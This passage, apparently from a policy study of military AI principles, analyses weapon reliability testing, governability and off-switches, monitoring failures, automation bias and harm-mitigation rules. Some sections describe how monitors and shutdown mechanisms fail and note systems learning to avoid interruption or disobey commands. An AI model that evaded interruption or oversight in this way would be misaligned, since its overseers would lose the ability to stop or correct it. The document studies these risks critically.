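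Measure I adds that, for systems that keep learning or receive continuous updates, States should ensure, for example by monitoring, that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Engineers could keep a fixed set of test scenes, including some in which the right decision is to hold fire, and reject any new version that does worse on them. The duty covers only safety features, such as a boundary that a drone must not cross. A drone that kept to its boundary but became worse at telling lorries from tanks might still satisfy the clause, unless its makers counted recognition as a safety feature.

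Monitoring also takes a long time to show that a system's failure rate has changed. Suppose a system failed once in 1,000 uses when the army accepted it. Over the next 3,000 uses, the army should expect about three failures. If it sees six, the failure rate may have doubled, but an unchanged system would produce six or more failures about 8 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, which is doubtful when a drone destroys itself along with whatever it hits.

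### How many clean trials are enough

A system that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. Let p be the probability that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 20.

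Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is approximately 3/n for large n. A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 per cent. The table starts from the failure rate a buyer wants to rule out and assumes the test range can run 20 trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, approximately | Time at 20 trials a day |
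|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 8 years |

The last row is a realistic standard, since it is roughly Patriot's rate of mistaken shootings per coalition sortie in 2003. Showing in advance that the rate was lower would have taken more test flights than the coalition flew in the month of major combat.

Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. With one failure, testers need about 4,750 trials to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, and with two they need about 6,300. If engineers repair the fault, they have changed the system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Even a system that passes may cause many accidents if an army uses it often enough. At one failure in 1,000 uses, 10,000 uses would produce about ten failures.

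Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials, since a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulation, and engineers still need real trials to find out how closely it matches the real world.

### Why the battlefield breaks the assumptions

The formula holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, which they rarely do in war. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 clean trials in good weather, which puts its failure rate there below one in 1,000. The army then flies 5 per cent of its missions in snow, where the drone fails one time in five. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times the rate the tests seemed to guarantee. Nearly all the failures come from the missions in snow.

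AI is especially prone to this because its performance often falls rapidly under distributional shift, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that even differences a person would consider irrelevant can cause the fall. They add that training on varied data is not a complete remedy, because developers who repeatedly adjust a system to do well at one test site may unintentionally fit it to that site. In their example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe underperforms in the tropics, even though its training included the tropics.

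The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with software. A gun that jams on one shot may not jam on the next, but a program given the same picture twice will often give the same answer. If testers fly 100 runs at each of 30 sites and the runs at each site are nearly identical, they may have tested only 30 situations, not 3,000. The bound is then close to 10 per cent. The same problem also arises in service, because 100 drones with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas mechanical faults usually affect one vehicle at a time.

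Software updates break the remaining assumption, that the army fields the system it tested. A team that changes its software every two weeks would need more than 200 trials a day to repeat the 3,000-trial demonstration for each version. Engineers can reuse some of the old results if they can show that a change does not affect most of the system's behaviour. That is plausible for a new map display but much harder to argue for a retrained neural network, because retraining may have slightly changed every internal value.

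No army can test every system this heavily, so someone has to choose which ones get the most scrutiny. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for any system that meets two conditions. It must depend on AI methods that bring specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or drifting after deployment, and at least one of its AI functions must contribute to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises. The proposal includes programs that only advise, so it would cover the one in case C, which labels a warehouse as a command post. This threshold seems right, since acting on a bad recommendation can lead to as many deaths as a mistaken launch.

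### What the published numbers show

Armed forces publish very little about how well their software recognises targets. The best-known figures come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024 on the American Maven system. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. The software may have changed in the almost three years since then, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy today. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones.

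The old figures still show how much the weather can matter, but they omit how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, which a commander needs to know at least as much. Suppose the software recognises 60 per cent of tanks and mislabels one civilian vehicle in 100. In a district with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag about six tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so most of its alerts will be wrong. Even if it recognised 95 per cent of tanks, about half of its alerts would be wrong. On a road with 100 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, nearly every alert from the same software would be right. These percentages are therefore almost useless for deciding whether to trust an alert unless the commander also knows the mix of vehicles.

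Patriot's record in 2003 is more informative in this respect because it comes from combat and includes mistaken shots. But it is a small sample from an old system and provides little evidence about modern image recognition.

### Fewer testers in the United States

In the United States, an independent office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks such claims. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E oversees them and judges whether new weapons work as intended before they reach the troops. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

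Counts of the earlier workforce differ. Military Times reported 94 people at the time of the order, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts, many of them presumably vacant. The workforce had recovered to 45 people by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises the GAO's audit. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space.

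GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. The Pentagon also terminated all the tasks that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre it funds, carried out for the office, according to a letter from the institute's head to staff obtained by CBS News. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

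The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged, rather than from staff cuts. The bigger gap is in the "middle tier", a route for fielding weapons faster. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts, and staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would have caught.

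Outsiders can also see less of the results now. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office took its public reports off its website, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones. A defence official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, since a list of known faults would help an enemy plan a deception like the one in case E. But the reports also let the public check whether the Pentagon had fixed those faults.

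The Pentagon office responsible for the department's AI principles is also short of staff. The Vanguard USA's *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs* reports an October 2026 GAO finding that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

None of this formally contradicts the American reliability principle, because the services can keep testing. Hegseth has also argued for speed, saying in November 2025 that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This reasoning has some force, since soldiers without a working air defence may die while a better one is being tested. But whether a particular delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how often the untested weapon would fail, which can only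 be learned by testing it.

### Whether a reliable system is a safe one

The case for treating accidents as failures of reliability rests on four premises:

- Accidents happen only when a system fails to perform its intended function.
- The army uses the system in the conditions in which testers measured it.
- Failures occur at a steady rate that no opponent can influence.
- Fewer failures mean less harm.

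If all four premises are true, a system with a low measured failure rate will cause few accidents. But the bomb that cuts off the hospital's power contradicts the premise that accidents require a failure, unless the bomb's "intended function" includes sparing the hospital. No test of the bomb alone could measure whether it does that.

Case A, in which a faulty sensor sends a drone's weapon into a house, suits the argument best, because better sensors would fail less often and fewer houses would be destroyed. But the harm also depends on how the drone responds to a fault. Suppose two models each suffer a sensor fault once in 1,000 flights. One flies home when its readings stop making sense, and the other carries on and fires. Only the second is likely to hit a house, even though both are equally prone to faults.

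Making a system safer can even make it less reliable. Engineers might fit a second, independent sensor and allow the drone to fire only if the two agree. Both sensors would be wrong on only about one flight in a million, but at least one would be wrong on about two flights in 1,000, so the drone would abandon twice as many missions. A buyer who counted completed missions would rate the safer drone as less reliable. Perrow's warning that backups add complexity also applies, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds if the same fog can blind both sensors.

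In case B, the desert drone attacks a bus in a snowy town. Its test results are still accurate for the desert, but they do not show how it will perform in the town. A defender of the reliability approach can reply that the town was outside the drone's defined use, so whoever sent it there is at fault. That is fair if the limits of that use were clear and the commander knew them. In a fast campaign, though, the front may move from farmland into suburbs within a day, and the weather may change before the drone can be tested again. Even if the drone rarely fails in the desert, the passengers' safety then depends on somebody noticing that conditions have changed, or on the drone detecting the change itself, as measure J envisages.

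In Case E, where enemy troops send false signals and a drone destroys a civilian lorry, the failure rate cannot be assumed to be steady. In tests, a drone might misread one signal in 1,000. An enemy who discovers that signal can transmit it repeatedly, and the drone may then be wrong nearly every time. The 3/n formula does not apply here, because it assumes that the signals arrive by chance. Testers can include deception among the stated conditions, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires, but this protects the drone only against tricks that they or their intelligence services have thought of.

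Singapore's decision to separate "robust" from "reliable" therefore looks sensible, at least for planning tests. Repeated trials can give a reasonable estimate of how often a system makes ordinary mistakes. To learn how easily the system can be fooled, an army has to get skilled people to try to fool it, and their failure in a month is poor evidence that an enemy will fail in a year.

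## Governability: detecting and stopping a system that misbehaves

Testing cannot find every fault, and an enemy will look for the ones that testers missed. Armed forces therefore need a way to limit the damage when a system goes wrong in use. Governability is the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Disengaging a weapon means breaking off its attack, after which it might fly home or wait for orders. Deactivating a system means shutting it down, which is simple for a program on a server but much harder for an armed drone above a town.

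Of the seven texts that Liivoja compares, only the American and NATO texts list governability as a separate principle. The Political Declaration contains a similar measure without calling it governability. The comparison shows no equivalent in the British, Singaporean, CCW or REAIM texts.

### How the American wording changed

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed the American principle in its *AI Principles* in October 2019. The board wanted AI systems to be able to detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and it wanted designers to provide for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of any system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The secretary of defense adopted a shorter version in February 2020, which refers to "unintended consequences" and to the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that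 demonstrate "unintended behavior".

"Consequences" is broader than "harm" but gives engineers less guidance, because they can design a check for people near a target but not for every unintended outcome. The board had already defined "harm" broadly in a footnote to include damage to the Pentagon's own infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions.

The Pentagon dropped the words "human or automated", which left open who or what should stop the system. A weapon with only a manual switch could satisfy the 2020 text, and so could one that only shuts itself down. The board had mentioned automated shutdown because it thought that scale, speed and cost would make constant human supervision impossible. Dropping "escalatory" matters most for case F, in which the automated defences of two states exchange fire. The board had such interactions with an adversary's systems in mind and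 compared them to flash crashes.

The board also considered whether the Pentagon should insist on being able to disable every AI system completely. It pointed out that the armed forces already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, such as artillery shells, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon. But it also thought it reasonable to worry about systems that learn to disobey commands. Its wording was a compromise between these concerns. Elsewhere the board was stricter, advising the Pentagon not to use a system if full deployment might lead to unintended harm. The adopted principle contains no such rule.

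In June 2026 the president introduced a related term, "controllability", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could be a software patch a month later, so a system might be controllable in this sense without an off-switch. Including "outcomes" is an improvement, though, because it covers what happened on the ground as well as the machine. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change".

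### NATO's clause and measure J

NATO's 2021 principle of governability covers how the allies both develop and use AI applications. Applications must allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. NATO's text mentions switching a system off only as an example, whereas the Pentagon had specifically committed itself to having that ability a year earlier.

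The Political Declaration went through the same change. The February 2023 version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, nearly copied the Pentagon's principle. States should design and engineer military AI so that it has both abilities, and should also adopt other safeguards against serious failures. Under measure J of the November text, states should adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures, and the two abilities are examples of these. Switching a system off is only one of the possible responses.

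| Text | Detecting and avoiding | Responding |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Unintended harm or disruption | Human or automated disengagement or deactivation |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Unintended consequences | Disengagement or deactivation |
| NATO, 2021 | Unintended consequences | Steps such as disengagement or deactivation |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Unintended consequences | Disengagement or deactivation, plus other safeguards |
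| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Unintended consequences, as one example of a safeguard | Any response, such as disengagement or deactivation |

Under the final wording of Measure J, a government could decide that a certain missile needs no off-switch because thorough testing is the more appropriate safeguard. That is defensible for a weapon that flies for 20 seconds but less so for one that circles over a district for hours, and the measure does not distinguish between them. The final wording is slightly broader in another respect, since it now covers all failures, not only serious ones.

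Between February and November, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also dropped a measure on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a suggestion that states discuss how to apply these practices to exports of military AI. The final version calls for states to train personnel to mitigate automation bias, which the earlier training measure did not mention. Some of the cuts probably made the text easier for other governments to endorse.

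### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets more exact rules for American weapons. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must show the operator the state of the system and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

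These rules do not guarantee that someone can stop every attack. An "operator-supervised" weapon allows an operator to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The directive treats such weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so officials can apparently also approve a weapon that nobody can override during an attack.

Such a weapon would need senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research in a second review. The reviewers then check that the military has a plan for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast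 enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change in algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review, so a plan to send a desert drone into snowy towns should trigger one.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people;
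- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Patriot would probably qualify for the directive's exemption from review for systems that defend bases, even though its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense concluded in 2023 that the revised directive mainly made the process clearer and imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

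The president's memorandum requires a yearly review of the directive once the overdue update is published. The update will show whether "controllability" adds anything to the existing rules on ending an engagement.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China includes the inability to stop a weapon in its definition of what it would prohibit. Its 2018 and 2022 working papers for the CCW's expert group listed five characteristics: lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, "impossibility for termination" (nobody can stop the weapon once it has started), indiscriminate killing, and "evolution" (the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected). The 2018 paper used the list to define lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2022 paper used it to define "unacceptable" ones. An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but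 people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must comply with international humanitarian law.

China's 2022 paper presents five characteristics of unacceptable weapons as a set. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding an off-switch. Few armies would in any case want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and that its users could not stop. The paper's definition of an acceptable weapon is much more demanding. A missile that nobody can recall in its last seconds would seem to fail it. A weapon could meet neither definition, and the paper does not settle what states should do about such a weapon.

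China's December 2021 position paper on military AI applies to a wider range of systems. It calls on states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this goes further than measure J, which mentions deactivation only as an example. But the paper is also non-binding, and China did not support the REAIM Blueprint in 2024.

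### Noticing the problem in time

An off-switch prevents an accident only if a person or the system itself detects the misbehaviour in time, the supervisor decides to step in, the command reaches the system, and stopping is safer than carrying on. If each condition is met 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are met about 66 per cent of the time. War can lower these odds, because the same jamming may confuse a drone's sensors and cut the radio link needed to stop it.

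An operator may have too little time to stop a misbehaving drone even when no enemy is interfering. Suppose an operator watches ten drones, looking at each screen for two seconds in turn. One drone begins to dive at a bus, which it will reach in 20 seconds. The video arrives a second late, the operator needs four seconds to understand the picture, and the command takes another second. The operator therefore has to reach the right screen within 14 seconds. The wait is equally likely to be anything up to 20 seconds, so the chance of stopping the drone in time is 14/20, or 70 per cent. With 20 drones, it falls to 35 per cent.

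The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems to recognise when they had left their intended conditions of use and, depending on the risk, ask an operator for guidance or halt. This suits faults with detectable signs, such as two sensors that disagree. It is harder when a system misidentifies something, because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Because faults are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the tank alerts in a district full of civilian vehicles. If one flight in 1,000 goes wrong and the monitor gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal flights, operators will see about 20 false alarms for every real one. After correctly dismissing 20 alarms, they are likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

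Some Pentagon AI projects may not even be monitored continuously after deployment. The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage, when teams may reasonably not have planned monitoring yet.

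### Reaching the system

An operator can shut a system down remotely only while connected to it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dependence on a continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. CSIS gives this as a reason to make drones more autonomous. If armies follow that advice, they will use autonomous drones mostly in places where a command to stop is least likely to get through.

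Engineers could design a drone to stop whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. Limits on time and area are better because a drone that may attack only inside a certain square, and only for the next 30 minutes, can stop without a radio signal. However, it must be able to determine its position, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals. These limits also do not protect civilians inside the square, such as passengers on a bus.

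An enemy who learned how to send the shutdown command could disarm a whole force at once, so the Pentagon requires protection against tampering and cyberattack. Under the president's memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The provision followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government has an interest in preventing a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle. But a supplier may be the first to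 notice a fault that affects every copy of its software, and under this rule it would have to persuade officials before it could act. The rule's effect on safety therefore depends on how quickly officials respond.

### When stopping is dangerous

Holding fire is usually the safer choice for a drone that hunts lorries, since the lorry will often still be there the next day, but air defence is different. Suppose a battery's computer identifies an approaching object as a ballistic missile aimed at a barracks, but the object might be a friendly jet with a crew of two. If it is a missile and the battery holds fire, there is an even chance that 50 soldiers will die, so the expected loss is 25 lives. Assume the battery always destroys what it fires at, and let q be the probability that the object is the jet.

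Firing then leads to 2q deaths on average, and holding fire leads to 25(1 − q). Holding fire is less deadly only if q is greater than 25/27, or about 93 per cent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold falls to 25/225, or about 11 per cent. Lawful decisions involve more than counting deaths, but the example shows why no single rule about when to stop can suit every weapon or airspace.

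The Pentagon's broad definition of "failure" reflects this difficulty, since it covers both a battery that shuts down during an attack and one that fires at a friendly aircraft.

Systems that learn from experience create a further problem, because interruptions can affect what they learn. If a drone is rewarded in training for each completed mission and its operators often interrupt it near a certain river, it may learn to avoid the river or to prefer routes where nobody interrupts it, though its designers intended neither. The board cited *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which showed that some learning methods can learn the best behaviour despite interruptions. This result concerns what a system learns and does not show that interrupting it is safe for people nearby.

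### Whether the supervisor will step in

Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people will not overrule a machine, even when they could. Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received sound advice throughout and scored about 85 per cent. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small and did not involve combat, but its participants were professionals working in their own field.

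Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a setting closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw pictures of targets labelled as enemies or allies. They then classified an unlabelled picture from memory and decided whether to fire. After each choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and about 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from around 70 per cent to little better than chance.

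The task was designed to be uncertain, and a person who is unsure has some reason to take a second opinion. The participants were also not soldiers, and nobody died if they were wrong. Even so, they gave a great deal of weight to a source that had not proved reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those with greater knowledge. A short course could therefore lead new operators to rely too much on AI at first, though the study compared people with different levels of experience and did not follow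 anyone through training.

Professional experience helps people catch a system's errors, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

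These studies mostly concern people who accept bad advice. A supervisor may also miss a problem because the machine gives no warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually alerted them to important events. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. A warning system that the Pentagon installs to make a weapon governable could make its operators less watchful.

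None of these experiments reproduces the pressure on a soldier. An operator who wrongly stops a defensive weapon may have to answer for the deaths of comrades, while one who lets it fire can point to its approval and test record. That would discourage even operators who distrust the machine from intervening. The Army's training had also discouraged intervention by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

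### Cases A, C and F

An off-switch is best suited to accidents like Case A, in which a sensor fault sends a drone's weapon into a house. The fault may show up as a disagreement between sensors, and breaking off the attack has few drawbacks. Whether the off-switch works still depends on the weapon's speed. The operator of a slow drone with a live video link has a reasonable chance of stopping the attack, but a missile that covers its last three kilometres at 300 metres per second leaves only ten seconds. In that time only an automatic check is likely to help, which is a good reason to regret the removal of the phrase "human or automated" from the American text.

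In case C, a program mislabels a warehouse as a command post and an officer orders a strike. Headquarters can switch the program off, but nobody has a reason to, because the wrong label looks like the correct ones. After the strike, switching it off can only prevent further mistakes, and the military first has to find out what was in the warehouse and trace the error to the program.

Measure J and the president's definition of controllability, which refers to outcomes, both apply to such a program, but Directive 3000.09 probably does not. CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The directive would then cover targeting networks that act on their own, but not case C, because an officer approved the strike. People in the experiments often accepted wrong advice, so the officer's approval is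 a weak reason to exempt the program from the rules on monitoring.

Case F is the hardest. Each state's defence system is doing what its designers intended, so the states might not detect any misbehaviour until both systems have fired. Human operators are probably too slow to break the cycle, and an automatic cut-off would have to detect the pattern without mistaking a real attack for a misunderstanding. Even a perfect switch stops only one state's system. If that state shuts down its defences while the other's keep firing, it may lose the ships or soldiers its system was protecting, and its commanders know this when they decide whether to use the switch.

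## Harm reduction and safety as separate principles

Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and governability concerns whether anyone can stop it. Britain has a principle that starts with the people at risk, so an official who follows it asks who could be harmed before asking which faults, misuses or misjudgments could cause the harm. India and Japan list safety as a separate heading, which sounds similar but raises different questions.

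### Britain's two principles about harm

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles. Under the fourth, "bias and harm mitigation", those responsible for an AI system must "proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms". The duty applies when they first introduce the system, and again whenever it learns, changes or moves to a new setting. The ministry's examples of harm range from poor protection of personal data to "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability", but it is particularly concerned about discrimination caused by skewed data. The measures it names are tackling bias in algorithms, curating data carefully, setting safeguards and performance thresholds, managing environmental effects, and applying strict criteria to new systems and to old ones in new settings.

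The principle requires staff to reduce harms only "wherever possible", and only harms "beyond those already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks". Because the law accepts some incidental harm, the principle covers accidents but apparently not the two civilian deaths that the commander in case D correctly expects. It is still unusually broad. In Liivoja's comparison, the American, NATO and British lists all contain a principle about bias, but only the British principle also covers harm.

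The first British principle, human-centricity, is broader still. Officials must assess all of a system's effects, good and bad, on the ministry's own personnel, on civilians and on the targets of attacks. They should give priority to human life and wellbeing while taking account of military necessity. The ministry says that using a system may be unethical if its harm outweighs its benefits, but that not using AI may sometimes be unethical too. Because human-centricity also covers intended effects, it applies to the deaths in case D, which fall outside harm mitigation.

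Safety is not one of Britain's five principles for military AI. Britain handles it through a separate regime with its own regulator, the Defence Safety Authority. The ethics panel that advised on the principles had no part in the policy on AI safety.

### Who assesses and who approves

The UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into instructions in JSP 936, whose first part is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In it, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. The instructions cover software that recognises targets, decision-support programs and language models used in personnel work, but not common office tools whose output carries little risk.

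A project team begins by listing everyone the system might affect and assessing the impact on each group, separately for every mode or level of autonomy. It should consider physical safety, health, food, livelihoods, political freedom, culture, the environment and access to information. The ministry says there are seven factors but lists these eight. The team must also check the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm, and plan how to monitor and reduce any harm that may arise.

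A second strand of work comes from safety engineering, which requires the team to carry out a hazard analysis to find dangers that AI introduces, including those from faulty training data. The team must report any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, because the remedy may lie outside the software. For example, a team might deal with an unreliable target classifier by changing when the weapon can arm.

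Each use of AI then receives a risk rating based on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project. "Minor" and "moderate" risks stay within the organisation running the project, such as the Army. "Major" risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments. The most serious go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams must assess the risk at the start and again whenever a material change in the project's scope or outputs alters the overall risk.

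The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", so it is too low if they work less well than expected. Suppose a drone wrongly dives at a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 missions, and its designers expect the operator to stop 99 per cent of such dives. The remaining risk is one in 100,000 missions. If the operator is watching ten screens and stops only 70 per cent, the risk is three in 10,000, or 30 times higher. An assessor who accepts the designers' figure may send the project to a much more junior official than the actual risk requires. The method makes sense only if somebody has tested the safeguards as carefully as the system.

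Each of the ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that assurance is in place for its AI projects. If a system moves from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Every year the organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The UK Defence Journal reports that, according to the ministry's 2025 progress report, all the major organisations have appointed their officers.

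Under the strictest rule, staff must safely halt development or deployment if severe harms are occurring, significant harms are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and may not resume until they can manage the risks. They must also take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out until the right level of management has reviewed it. Britain has no governability principle, and this rule fills part of the gap. However, because it relies on decisions by staff and managers, it would be too slow to stop a drone in mid-dive.

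How much of this happens in practice is hard to judge from outside. The ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" when it published it, and it allows teams to tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Part 2 contains the detailed method for rating risks. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams made with the ministry's research laboratory, listed Part 2 in July 2025 as unavailable to the general public, so outsiders cannot see how officials distinguish a "major" risk from a "moderate" one. The ministry also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

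### Other texts that mention accidents or safety

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains the word "accidents" only once, in the preamble, where states agree that a principled approach should "minimize unintended bias and accidents". None of the ten measures uses the word. Liivoja cites measure J for the quoted phrase, apparently by mistake. The placement has some practical importance because the endorsing states undertake to implement the measures, not the preamble, so a government could carry out all ten without counting its accidents.

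Civilians also appear only once, in measure B, where states agree to consider how AI could help them apply humanitarian law and better protect civilians. This is close to the positive side of Britain's human-centricity principle, but states need only consider such uses.

India published its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence on 17 October 2024. A part of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, developed it. The official announcement, reprinted in DRDO (2024), lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Officials described the framework as risk-based, with criteria for judging a system and guidelines on how developers can meet them.

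India separates safety from reliability, but the organisation's chairman blurred the distinction at the launch by calling reliability and robustness essential to prevent "mission failures and unintended consequences". The announcement does not define safety or specify whom the principle should protect. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, argues that the country's defence AI rules depend on internal practice and lack explicit, enforceable mechanisms, so an organisation that ignores them faces no statutory penalty. If so, the wording of the safety principle matters less than whether anyone checks compliance.

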